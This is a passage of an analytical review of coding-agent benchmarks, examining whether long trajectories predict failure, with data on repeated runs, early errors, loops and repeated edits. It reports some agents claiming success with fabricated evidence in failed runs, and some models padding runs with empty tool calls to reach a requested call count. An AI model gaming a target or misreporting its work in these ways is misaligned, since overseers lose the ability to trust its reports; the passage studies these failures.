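Among the seven recent models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested, a model's median step count has almost no relation to its score. The rank correlation, calculated from their results, is about 0.03. The two leading models differ greatly in run length. The middle half of runs took 26 to 44 steps for GPT-6 Astra and 128 to 205 for Claude Opus 5.5. On the 14 tasks where their average scores differed by at least 40 points, Opus 5.5 was ahead on 8 and Astra on 6. Someone could usually tell from the step counts which of the two models had produced a run, but would have little idea which had done better.

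So whether failed runs look longer or shorter on a fixed task depends on which agents are compared. This matters for ratings because raters often compare two agents on one task. A rater who prefers longer runs might slightly favor the stronger agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, but would favor Kimi K2 Thinking over GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 resolved 42 more tasks.

### Long runs as a habit

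Equally successful agents can have trajectories of very different lengths. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) describes three tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each resolved in all five of their runs, using the same scaffold. Opus 5's average ranged from 62 to 70 actions across the tasks, and Sol's ranged from 12 to 20.

Part of the difference comes from how the models divide up the work. In one case, Opus 5 made narrow searches and limited how much output came back, while Sol read up to 800 lines of a file with a single command. Sol also edited files with short Python scripts that could make several changes at once. The rest of the difference comes from Opus 5's additional checking. On one task, it ran tests an average of 12.4 times, compared with 3.4 for Sol. These checks might matter on a harder task, but they could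 not have improved the result here because both models always succeeded.

These differences are too consistent to be due to chance. Badertdinov and Golubev examined 60 pairs of agents that shared a scaffold and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed clearly in at least one of three measures: the number of actions, the share spent on exploration, and the number of test runs. As a check, they split one agent's repeated runs into two halves and compared the halves. The number of actions differed clearly in only 6.3% of these splits, close to the 5% that chance alone would produce.

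Developers can also set an agent's typical trajectory length through its instructions. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, built a scaffold that encourages Claude models to act more and deliberate less by giving them a target such as "make 50+ tool calls". When they tried the same prompt with Gemini and Grok models, the agents frequently made empty tool calls until they reached the target. Those calls would increase the measured length of the runs without advancing the task.

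Training can also change run length. *SWE-Master* (2026) compares two versions of a coding model, one trained to imitate example runs and one trained with reinforcement learning. In both versions, longer runs were less likely to succeed, which the paper attributes to harder tasks. But the version trained with reinforcement learning had longer runs, many of them 120 to 140 turns, and ran commands and edited files more often. If this training also raises the success rate, as intended, successful runs could be longer than failed ones when the two versions are compared on contested tasks, even though failed runs are longer within each version.

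### What separated strong agents from weak ones

Mehtiyev and Assunção give two examples in which length can't explain the outcome because the runs were equally or almost equally long. One is the task django-15863, which needs a one-line fix to a function in the web framework Django that loses precision when it formats decimal numbers. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet resolved the task in 37 actions. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked the result several times. SWE-agent with GPT-4 failed after 36 actions. It found the right file, but its repeated edits produced 28 syntax errors, and it never ran the project's tests.

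CodeSweep with Kimi K2 and SWE-agent with GPT-4 both took 32 steps on astropy-13579, a task from an astronomy library. CodeSweep read several files first, tried a series of fixes that failed, and eventually reached a passing test and resolved the task. SWE-agent edited the code in its first step and then alternated between edits and runtime errors until the end.

Across the 19 agents, three habits tracked the share of tasks resolved:

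| Habit of the agent | Rank correlation with share of tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the whole run on validation, such as running tests | +0.50 |

The first two rows are partly the same finding, because an agent that waits until its ninth step to edit can make very few edits in its first ten. At the extremes, Claude 3 Opus typically edited immediately, while an agent with Claude Opus 4.5 waited about nine steps.

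The link with validation is less certain, because with only 19 agents, a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from just above 0 to about 0.8. Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 spent 39.3% of its steps on validation and resolved 79.2% of the tasks, but the Trae scaffold with a Doubao model spent 0.1% of its steps on validation and resolved 78.5%.

These correlations are over 19 agents, not 9,374 runs. They show that agents with certain habits resolve more tasks, but not that a given agent does better on runs where it edits later, or that telling a weak agent to wait would help it. An older model may both edit too early and write worse code, so early edits could be a sign of weakness without causing it.

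The habits seem to belong mainly to the agent, especially its model. When Mehtiyev and Assunção sorted tasks by the size of the correct fix, the six agents they examined behaved much the same on small fixes as on large ones. Claude 4 Sonnet also behaved similarly in two very different scaffolds. In SWE-agent, with about 350 characters of instructions, it took a median of 56 steps, performed 18.2 validation actions per run, and resolved 66.6% of the tasks. In OpenHands, with 5,602 characters of instructions, it took a median of 60 steps, performed 20.0 validation actions per run, and resolved 70.4%.

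Agents that use the same model also tend to have similar outcomes. Two agents with the same recent Claude model had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks, compared with 71% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents with the same scaffold but different models had the same outcome on 47% to 88% of tasks. The 19 agents are therefore less independent than they look, because several use the same model and probably behave similarly.

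Results from other sets of agents raise further doubts about validation as a predictor of success. Of the six models in Chen and colleagues' study, the three with the highest success rates created new test files least often. GPT-5.2 created them on 2.4% of tasks and resolved 71.8%, while MiniMax M2 created them on 98.6% and resolved 61.0%. The rank correlation over the six models is about −0.6. This doesn't directly contradict the +0.50, since Chen and colleagues counted only new test files and an agent can also validate its work with the project's existing tests. But it shows that the sign of the correlation can depend on the agents and on what counts as validation. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had identical success rates on SWE-bench Verified despite testing their work quite differently. Opus 4.6 relied increasingly on existing tests in the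 second half of a run, while Gemini relied on tests it wrote itself until near the end.

Comparing the contents of runs on the same task doesn't remove the problem of agent identity either. Shu and colleagues aligned failed runs with resolved runs of the same task and recorded where they diverged. When GPT-5.4 ran in both Codex and OpenCode, the failed run chose noticeably different files from the resolved one in 95.0% of comparisons. But the two scaffolds differed in this way in 93.0% of their comparisons overall, so the difference was only weakly associated with failure. For Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and OpenCode, the figures were 38.5% and 18.6%, so the association was stronger.

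### One run per agent and task

Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that their data are observational, so differences in tools and instructions, as well as in models, may affect the results. Developers also collected the runs at different times. The tasks are all in Python and come from 12 open-source projects. The set of contested tasks depends on which agents are included, because a stronger agent could resolve a task that all the others failed, and a weaker one could fail a task that all the others resolved.

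The most important limit is that each agent tried each task only once. The same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In the repeated runs that Ben Sghaier and colleagues collected, about one pair in eight had different outcomes. A single failure may be bad luck, and with 19 agents, bad luck alone can make a task contested. If every agent had a 95% chance of resolving a task, the chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. The comparison would then be between one unlucky run and 18 others, and the difference in length might reflect only which agent was unlucky.

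Because each agent attempted each task only once, the data also can't show whether an agent's longer attempts at a task fail more often than its shorter ones. Testing this requires several runs by the same agent on the same task, which hold both the difficulty and the agent fixed.

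## The same agent on the same task, run several times

If one agent's failed runs on a bug are longer than its successful runs on the same bug, differences in task difficulty or agent ability can't explain the gap. Repeated runs are therefore the cleanest test of the link between length and failure, short of changing how the agent works. The largest such comparison found only a weak link. An agent's cheapest run on a task succeeded slightly less often than its second cheapest, and success rates did not rise further in more expensive runs.

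### Why identical runs come apart

A language model picks each token partly at random, using probabilities that depend on everything already in the log, so one different word can change the rest of the run. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with ten attempts per task for each combination of model, scaffold and randomness setting. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. Setting the randomness to zero only delayed this, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still change the calculation slightly.

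In one example, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a missing method in Django's Paginator class. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the method in a place that caused a syntax error. The second searched the whole directory, explored the code more widely, and resolved the task.

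Run length also varies a lot. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using the same simple scaffold.

| Model | Mean steps | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3 | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10.5 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.8 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.9 | 68.9% |

Mehta doesn't report whether the longer runs failed more often.

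Only tasks with mixed outcomes, where the same agent resolved at least one run and failed at least one, can answer that question, and they are a minority. The success rates that Bjarnason and colleagues report imply that five runs per task would give mixed outcomes on about 37% of tasks for the model DeepSWE-Preview in one scaffold, and on about 27% for the stronger Devstral 2 in another. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, found mixed outcomes within three attempts for 28.0% of its model-task pairs.

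The comparison also has to be between an agent's failed and resolved runs on the same task. Pooling runs across tasks would again mostly compare hard tasks with easy ones, no matter how many times the agent tried each one.

### Four runs on each of 500 tasks

Bai and colleagues ran eight models in OpenHands, four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Runs on the same task differed by up to thirtyfold in total tokens, though that figure may compare different models. The variation was greatest on the most expensive tasks.

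Input tokens grow faster than the number of rounds, so a run that uses twice as many input tokens may have only about 41% more rounds. Individual actions also affect cost. In one 31-round run by Sonnet 4.5, the cost per round jumped whenever the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote a script. Ranking runs by cost therefore ranks them only roughly by length.

Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each task from cheapest to most expensive, then used a regression to compare the success rate at each rank with that of the cheapest runs. The success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off.

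Their descriptions of accuracy at the highest cost levels are inconsistent. They write in the main analysis that it "saturates", but in the introduction and on the project's web page, *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), they write that it degrades. The choice of measure may partly explain the difference, since the main analysis uses input tokens, while an appendix that uses output tokens reports a decline at higher costs. Levelling off is the safer interpretation for total cost because input tokens make up most of it.

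Averaging over all 500 tasks also makes any link between rank and outcome look weaker than it is, because tasks where all four runs have the same outcome add no difference between ranks. If a quarter of the tasks have mixed outcomes, an overall gap of 2 percentage points between two ranks is a gap of 8 points on those tasks.

### GPT-5's successful runs cost more than its failed ones

In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) reanalysed the GPT-5 runs from this dataset to find out what it costs to rerun failed tasks. The results also show whether failed runs cost more than resolved ones on the same task.

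Huang simulated a service that tries each task up to four times and stops at the first success, and averaged the results over every order of the four recorded runs. One attempt completed 59.7% of the tasks and up to four attempts completed 70.0%. These and the intermediate figures imply that GPT-5 resolved 230 tasks in all four runs and 150 in none. The other 120 tasks had mixed outcomes, with one success on 30, two on 26 and three on 64.

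Huang then repeated the calculation after giving all four runs on a task their average cost. The ratio of the cost per completed task at four attempts to the cost at one attempt was 0.38% higher with the recorded costs than with the averages (95% interval 0.14% to 0.64%). Recorded costs can raise this ratio only if resolved runs tend to cost more than failed runs on the same task, because the simulated service is more likely to pay for a resolved run than for a failed one. On a task with one success and three failures, for example, it always pays for the success but pays for each failure only half the time.

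A shift of 0.38% sounds negligible, but it comes from a minority of the tasks. For a task with $s$ successes in four runs, using recorded costs changes the expected spending by

$$\frac{4-s}{4(s+1)} \times (\text{mean cost of resolved runs} - \text{mean cost of failed runs}).$$

The gap across the 120 mixed tasks works out to about 9 cents, with a range of roughly 3 to 15 cents. This is substantial, given that the average run cost about 42 cents. But it is a weighted average, and more than half the weight falls on the 30 tasks with a single success.

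Across tasks in the same data, GPT-5 still showed the usual pattern of spending more on the tasks it tended to fail. When Huang gave every run the overall average cost, the cost of retrying fell by about 8%, because tasks that need more attempts also cost more per run. Within a task, however, GPT-5's failed runs were cheaper than its successful ones. A similar reversal appears when different agents attempt the same task, but differences between agents can't explain this one.

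This result may not hold for other models. Huang did the same calculation for four configurations of customer-service agents, and the direction of the relationship varied among them. No comparable result exists for most of the other coding models. The ten-attempt data from Bjarnason and colleagues could provide one, but their main analysis concerns the reliability of benchmark scores, and Huang used only the pass/fail results from those runs.

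This comparison matters to raters because developers often train an agent by having it attempt one task several times and rewarding the better attempts. If the GPT-5 result is typical, a rater who favors the more expensive of two attempts would pick the successful one slightly more often than chance. If accuracy levels off or falls at high cost, favoring the more expensive attempt would raise costs without producing more successes.

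### Repeated file actions and tasks that no model resolved

Bai and colleagues found that agents returned to the same files to view and edit them far more often in their expensive runs. They interpret this as inefficient searching, although they note that not every expensive run fits that description. Some increase is unavoidable, since a run with more actions has more chances to return to a file. An agent may also have good reason to reread a file it has just changed.

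Repetition was also common in successful work. On the 230 tasks that every model resolved, around half of the file actions by Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 were repeats on the same file. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 repeated themselves less and used fewer tokens. So the number of repeated actions depends partly on the model, and a high count doesn't by itself mean that a run is failing.

Every model failed on another 100 tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than 500,000 extra tokens on these compared with the tasks that every model resolved, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million extra. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably detect an unsolvable task and stop. That would explain long failures on such tasks, but these tasks can't be used to compare failed and successful runs of the same task, because no run succeeded.

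### Agents' forecasts of their own cost

If agents could predict which tasks would take a lot of work, their forecasts could help show whether a long run was expected or a sign of trouble. Bai and colleagues tested this by asking the same agents to estimate their token use before starting. The agent could explore the code and run existing tests, but had to submit an estimate instead of a fix. The prompt included a worked example, and the agent had to give a separate estimate for each phase of the work. Each model made three forecasts per task.

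The models' forecasts correlated only weakly to moderately with actual token use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation. For input tokens, the highest correlation was 0.38, for Kimi K2. All the models underestimated token use, especially for input tokens, where their forecasts stayed low even as actual use reached millions.

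Without the worked example, most models failed to give an estimate as instructed. The two that still did, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had correlations between 0.12 and 0.21, and their underestimates grew.

Forecasting cost more than twice as much as the task itself for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. It cost about a third as much as the task for Sonnet 4.5, and less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

Human ratings of difficulty also predicted token use poorly. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the time experts thought a developer would need and the tokens agents used was 0.32. Of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. Adjusting for rated difficulty, instead of comparing runs on the same task, would leave much of the variation between tasks unaccounted for.

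### Two comparisons that fix less than they seem to

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger link between failure and length. The benchmark has 26 tasks, each a series of 5 to 15 requests that the agent carries out in one continuing workspace. The agent gets the next request only if its code passes all the tests so far. Thirteen agents made four attempts at each task. At the same point in the series, failing attempts used 1.1 to 3.1 times as many output tokens as passing ones.

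This comparison is between requests at the same position in the series, but it appears to pool different agents and tasks, and agents differ widely in how much they write. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 734,000 output tokens per full task, compared with 50,000 for Claude Opus 4.7. The largest ratio, at the sixth request, is based on only 54 failures, so a few wordy agents could account for much of it.

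The records also overrepresent passing runs. At the first request, where the ratio was 1.1, the comparison includes 2,760 passes and 723 failures, a pass rate of 79%. But even the best of four attempts passed that request only 46.7% of the time on average. The comparison also includes more runs than the 1,352 attempts the design called for. The logs contain resumed and fragmented runs, so some attempts probably appear more than once.

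Shen and colleagues warn against reading the result as causal, because a workspace in bad condition can make an agent both work harder and fail. In their benchmark, the agent itself had usually created that condition. A poor design choice at the second request can make the fifth request harder, even though every attempt receives the same instructions.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* compares runs of the same task by different agents. In each run, the agent had to find an issue in a private GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The main result of this comparison is that the median failed run used more than twice as many input tokens as the median completed run, but only six of the 46 runs failed.

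All six failures came from the five larger scaffolds. The two smallest scaffolds used about 15,000 tokens per run and never failed in the main experiment, so they pulled down the median only for completed runs. Leaving them out removes the gap:

| Runs in the five larger scaffolds | Completed runs, median input tokens | Failed runs, mean input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tools only | 119,916 | 78,225 |
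| GitHub's tool server attached | 187,954 | 180,744 |

The paper's totals don't support its median for failed runs either. Three of the six failures used less than 95,000 tokens each, and the other three used 542,232 in total. So the median of the six can't be higher than about 138,000, but the paper gives 181,806 in one place and 170,937 in another.

The study also repeated identical configurations up to three times with locally hosted models. Among a configuration's completed runs, the highest token count was typically 1.5 times the lowest, and 5.4 times in the most variable configuration. With that much chance variation, six failures spread over different scaffolds and models would be weak evidence about length even if the medians were right.

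### How an early mistake can cause both

Comparing runs of the same agent on the same task still doesn't show that extra length causes failure. The agent may make a mistake in its first few steps, such as misreading the bug, then spend many more steps trying to make the wrong idea work, and fail. The early mistake causes both the length and the failure, so cutting the run short would save money but not fix the bug.

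Success can also shorten a run, since an agent that finds the correct fix quickly and sees its tests pass has no reason to continue. Failed runs can be short or long. In *ScienceIDE*, a Qwen agent ran out of its budget on 37.3% of attempts and averaged 48.5 minutes on unsuccessful ones, while a Haiku agent never ran out and averaged 7.7 minutes.

If one agent fails on the same task both by stopping early and by running long, the two kinds of failure can cancel out in the average length. Suppose its successful runs take 30 steps, half of its failures stop at 15, and the other half continue to 45. Failed and successful runs then have the same average length, even though length strongly predicts the outcome. The cheapest and most expensive runs would fail more often than those in between. This could explain both the rise in accuracy that Bai and colleagues found between the cheapest run and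 the next, and the decline they report for output tokens.

The Django example shows why the cause is hard to identify from the logs. The successful run searched more widely, which may have led it to the right place in the code. But the two runs also differed in wording, in their first command and in everything that followed. With two runs, or even ten, a researcher can't tell whether the wider search caused the success or just happened to occur in the successful run.

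## What happens inside failed runs: loops, repeated edits and early stops

Researchers who have classified the actions inside failed runs find that most of them go wrong early. Their length depends largely on what the agent does next. Some agents keep trying variations of a fix that can't work and stop only when they hit a limit, while others stop within a few steps and report success. Loops are more common in failed runs than in resolved ones, but on SWE-bench Verified most runs that contain a loop still resolve the task.

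### When failure begins

Zhao and colleagues ran seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench and analysed 1,794 runs on 89 tasks, with more than 63,000 steps. 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run, then two people read the whole log and decided the final labels.

The annotators marked three points in each failed run. The decisive error is the mistake that eventually caused the failure, and lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course. The third is the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one. The median failed run had 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16.

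In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when a Git command failed because the folder was not a repository.

Agents usually had fewer steps to correct a decisive error than the gap between steps 7 and 12 suggests. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the error, and the median delay was one step. But 239 runs, about a fifth, stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error. Annotators can identify lock-in only in hindsight, because a run that recovers from the same position counts as a success. These figures therefore don't show that a second attempt from the same point would also have failed.

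Shu and colleagues found a similar early split on SWE-bench Verified by aligning failed runs with resolved runs of the same task. The two runs typically first worked on different functions about 20 steps before the failed run ended.

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to agents ignoring, forgetting or misreading information they already had, 32.8% to missing knowledge or ability, and 9.4% mainly to obstacles in the environment. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. For example, one agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which means only that a program for running commands as administrator is not installed. The agent assumed it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, and created it somewhere else.

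The decisive error in these runs typically comes about a quarter of the way through. This fits the pattern described earlier, in which one early mistake causes both the failure and the extra steps.

### Where the extra steps come from

Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did after lock-in.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps after lock-in |
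|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up almost at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |

The first two groups account for 39% of the failed runs but 68% of the steps after lock-in. A minority of failures could therefore produce much of the gap in average length between failed and resolved runs. The true share of very long failures may be higher, because Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that ended abnormally or did not finish. They attribute most of these to technical problems, but some may have run out of time.

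Bouzenia and Pradel give an extreme example of failed runs that continue until they reach a limit. They studied 120 runs, 40 from each of three bug-fixing agents, with about ten successes per agent. RepairAgent's successful runs averaged 22 iterations. Its failed runs averaged 40, which is also its cap, so practically all of them must have reached it.

Some of those iterations had little to do with the difficulty of the bug. In one run, RepairAgent reported at iteration 5 that its fix had passed all the tests. It then tried to refine the fix, submitted an empty one by mistake, and concluded that its earlier fixes had not worked. The run went on to iteration 38, although the correct patch had been available at iteration 6.

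Restarting gets an agent out of a loop, but it doesn't help if the agent then misreads the code in the same way. *ScienceIDE* describes nine failed attempts at three repair tasks in a physics program. All nine changed a natural logarithm to a base-10 logarithm in the same unrelated routine, although each task concerned a different physical quantity.

In Zhao and colleagues' data, successful and failed runs differed more in whether agents responded to errors than in whether errors occurred. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs, usually within about five steps.

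Part of that last gap comes from the method. Zhao and colleagues counted responses in a failed run only up to lock-in, which often came early. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent had more time to respond. The same flaw affects their finding that recovery attempts took a median of 5 steps in successful runs and 12 in failed ones, because a successful attempt ends when the agent fixes the problem, while a failed one can continue until the run ends.

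### How researchers detect loops

A loop is a stretch of a run in which the agent repeats the same or nearly the same action without gaining new information or making progress. Because a program can easily detect repetition but not progress, most automatic rules count repeated actions and treat an edit or test between them as a rough sign of progress.

Shu and colleagues wrote such rules for their 2,500 runs by five agents. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how often runs with each pattern failed. Across all runs, 27% failed.

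| Pattern | Rule | In resolved runs | In failed runs | Runs with the pattern that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 10 or more searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test | 41.1% | 56.1% | 34% |
| Re-reading | Same file read 3 or more times within 10 actions, with no edit to it | 34.0% | 44.7% | 33% |
| Edit oscillation | Read, edit, read again, at least twice on one file, where the edit fails or a later one overwrites it | 5.0% | 8.8% | 40% |
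| Repeated search | Same search query at least twice within 10 actions | 9.6% | 11.4% | 31% |

All four patterns are more common in failed runs, but none is a reliable sign of failure. Even among runs with edit oscillation, three in five resolved the task.

In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned the logs of 4,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified into graphs, one per run. The runs came from SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four models. Every distinct action is a node, and an arrow leads from each action to the next. If the agent repeats an earlier action exactly, the arrow leads back to that action's node, so a program can count the loops.

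For three of the models, failed runs generally had larger graphs with more loops. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception because it also did a lot of searching and repeated testing in successful runs. But Majgaonkar and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's failed runs were longer in SWE-agent, so the exception may depend on the settings or on how length is measured.

Liu and colleagues also reviewed a sample of the graphs by hand to see which repetitions were wasteful. They found wasteful patterns in how agents searched for the bug and edited the code, but judged none of the repetition that their program flagged during testing to be wasteful.

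### Identical retries

The simplest loop repeats an action exactly when nothing has changed since the last time, as in this invented example:

```
search for "parse_date"   ->   3 matches, all in dates.py
search for "parse_date"   ->   3 matches, all in dates.py
search for "parse_date"   ->   3 matches, all in dates.py
```

The agent's first search identified which file to open. Bouzenia and Pradel looked for repetition by manually comparing each action with the next. Running the same test twice counts as repetition only if the code has not changed in between.

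| Agent | Repeated actions, successful runs | Repeated actions, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% |

All three agents repeated themselves more in failed runs, but the evidence is limited. AutoCodeRover's runs are so short that its percentages for successful runs seem to be based on only 41 pairs of actions. RepairAgent, which repeated itself most, used GPT-3.5, an old model. For OpenHands, exact repetition was rare even in failed runs, so it can't explain much of their length.

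Looser forms of repetition were more widespread. Bouzenia and Pradel looked at sequences of four actions and found that in failed runs, RepairAgent often proposed one fix after another. In successful runs, it more often read code or explained the bug between fixes. When OpenHands failed, it tended to alternate between testing and fixing, or to spend long stretches searching.

A better test of whether repetition is useful is whether the agent acts on what it has just learned. In RepairAgent's failed runs, the result of one action had no influence on the next in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% in its successful runs. But a person has to judge each pair of steps, and the annotators could see how the run continued.

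### Edits that keep failing

Many scaffolds have an editing tool that replaces one piece of text with another. The agent must quote the old text exactly, and a small difference is enough to make the edit fail. Here is another invented example:

```
replace "if x == None" in utils.py     ->   error: text not found
replace "if x == None:" in utils.py    ->   error: text not found
replace "if (x == None)" in utils.py   ->   error: text not found
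```

These calls differ from one another, so a search for exact repeats would miss them. Liu and colleagues instead look for several failed edits in a row to the same file with no later success. In the worst case they describe, SWE-agent with the small model Devstral tried 183 times to replace text in utils.py and stopped only when it reached its cost limit.

The analysis also detects edits that fail because the old text occurs in several places, edits that replace text with itself, and edits that undo an earlier successful change. These problems were more common in failed runs, especially reversed edits and edits whose old text the tool could not find. Weaker models had more editing failures than Claude Sonnet 4.

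Repeated failed edits also occur in runs that succeed. On a Django task, SWE-agent with Devstral made the same failed edit twice. It escaped the loop by reopening the file instead of guessing at the text, then edited a different part of the file, ran its test and resolved the task.

The rules can misclassify this kind of recovery. Liu and colleagues treat a return from editing to reading as a sign of trouble if the agent's last edit failed and as normal work if it succeeded. The Devstral agent's return to the file therefore counts as a sign of trouble, although it led to the fix. Liu and colleagues also count a reversed edit as a bad pattern. In their example, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 changed a file, saw several tests fail, and restored the original. This wasted a few steps, but keeping the bad edit would have been worse.

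### Re-reading the same code

SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 also produced this sequence, which Liu and colleagues use to show how an agent can read overlapping parts of a file:

```
view dataarray.py, lines 2820 to 2850
view dataarray.py, lines 2827 to 2850
view dataarray.py, lines 2827 to 2900
```

The agent had apparently not located the end of the function. The second view showed nothing new, but the third added 50 lines, so only one of the two extra views was certainly wasted.

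Shu and colleagues' rule can't make that distinction because it uses only the file's name. It counts three views of three different parts of a long file as re-reading, just like three views of the same lines. This may be one reason the pattern appears in a third of resolved runs. Bai and colleagues also found frequent repeated file actions on tasks that every model resolved.

The share of runs that a rule flags also depends on the scaffold. When Shu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, the re-reading rule flagged 43.6% of runs in OpenCode but only 16.9% in Claude Code, although the success rates were similar. So a threshold that picks out unusual runs in one scaffold may flag ordinary runs in another.

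### Searching without editing

An agent can also search for a long time without changing anything. Liu and colleagues give this example from an astronomy library, again with DeepSeek-V3 in SWE-agent:

```
step 2   open the folder "coordinates"
step 3   view itrs.py
step 4   view altaz.py
step 5   view hadec.py
step 6   view icrs_observed_transforms.py
step 7   edit the code at the place it has found
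```

They classify this as inefficient because the agent read several files it did not edit. But the agent could not have known in advance which file contained the bug, and four reads are not many. Shu and colleagues require ten searches or reads in a row to flag a run, and their rule still flags 41.1% of resolved runs.

Shu and colleagues also tried to separate useful reading from aimless reading by checking whether the agent later edited the files it read. They used GPT-5.4 to label the steps, and flagged a run if the agent read at least five files and at least four of them never appeared in a later editing step. This rule flagged 47.2% of failed runs and 38.4% of resolved ones, so it separated them less well than counting searches did. Reading a file to rule it out, or to see how other code uses a function, is useful even if the agent never edits that file.

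Some strong agents also typically run long searches. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that made their first edit later tended to resolve more tasks. In Liu and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4 had more inefficient search patterns than weaker models but still resolved more tasks. Someone comparing two agents could therefore mistake careful searching for being lost.

### Hard tasks explain about half of the difference

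Loops are more common on hard tasks, which agents also fail more often. Shu and colleagues found search loops in 34.2% of runs on tasks that human annotators expected to take under 15 minutes, 49.5% of runs on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, and 67.6% of runs on longer tasks.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference comes from task difficulty. If failed and resolved runs within each of the three difficulty groups were equally likely to contain a search loop, failed runs would still contain one more often overall, about 50% versus 43%, because more of them come from the harder groups. That gap of about 6 percentage points is about 40% of the actual 15-point gap. By the same calculation, difficulty accounts for about half of the difference in re-reading and in edit oscillation.

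The remaining gap may overstate the link with failure, because three groups are a coarse measure of difficulty and the calculation pools five agents that behave differently. Shu and colleagues report that several of the patterns are less closely linked to failure among runs on the same task.

They also applied their rules unchanged to 1,330 runs on SWE-bench Pro. Search loops were again more common in failed runs, and re-reading slightly more common. But edit oscillation and repeated searches were now more common in resolved runs. Of the four patterns, only search loops had a fairly stable link with failure, but they are also the easiest to confuse with careful reading.

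### Which models loop and which give up

In *SWE-EVO*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) studied much larger tasks. In each of the 48 tasks, an agent must update a Python project from one release to the next, which requires changing 21 files on average. They limited SWE-agent to 100 model calls and used gpt-5-mini to label the main reason for each failure.

Two of the labels concern trajectory length. "Stuck in Loop" means the agent repeatedly reads, edits or runs tests without real progress. "Gave Up Prematurely" means it stops or declares failure while reasonable next steps remain. Both were more common in the older OpenAI models o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o than in GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1 also often got stuck in loops. Over 60% of GPT-5's failures came from misreading or ignoring the release notes, while Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b mostly understood the task but implemented it incorrectly.

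So the same older models failed both by looping and by stopping too soon, and the effects of these failures on average trajectory length can cancel out.

These labels are less reliable than those in Zhao and colleagues' study. Le and colleagues have not yet checked them against human judgements, and each of the OpenAI models named here failed only about 40 tasks, so one run changes a percentage by 2 or 3 points. Each run also gets only one label, for its most fundamental cause. If GPT-5 misread the release notes and then spent 50 steps in a loop, the run might count only as a misreading. GPT-5's low share of loops therefore doesn't show that its failed runs contained little repetition.

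### Short failures

Quick failures waste little computing time, but they are common, and some have technical causes. Liu and colleagues found that many DeepSeek-R1 runs ended early because the model's replies were not in the format the scaffold required. AutoCodeRover, the third agent in Bouzenia and Pradel's study, had a similar problem with replies that its scaffold could not interpret.

AutoCodeRover's design also keeps its failures short. The agent searches the code, locates the bug, writes a patch and stops without running any tests, so it never keeps working in response to a failed test. It averaged 6 iterations. Its failed and successful runs were about equally long, although the failed ones varied more in length.

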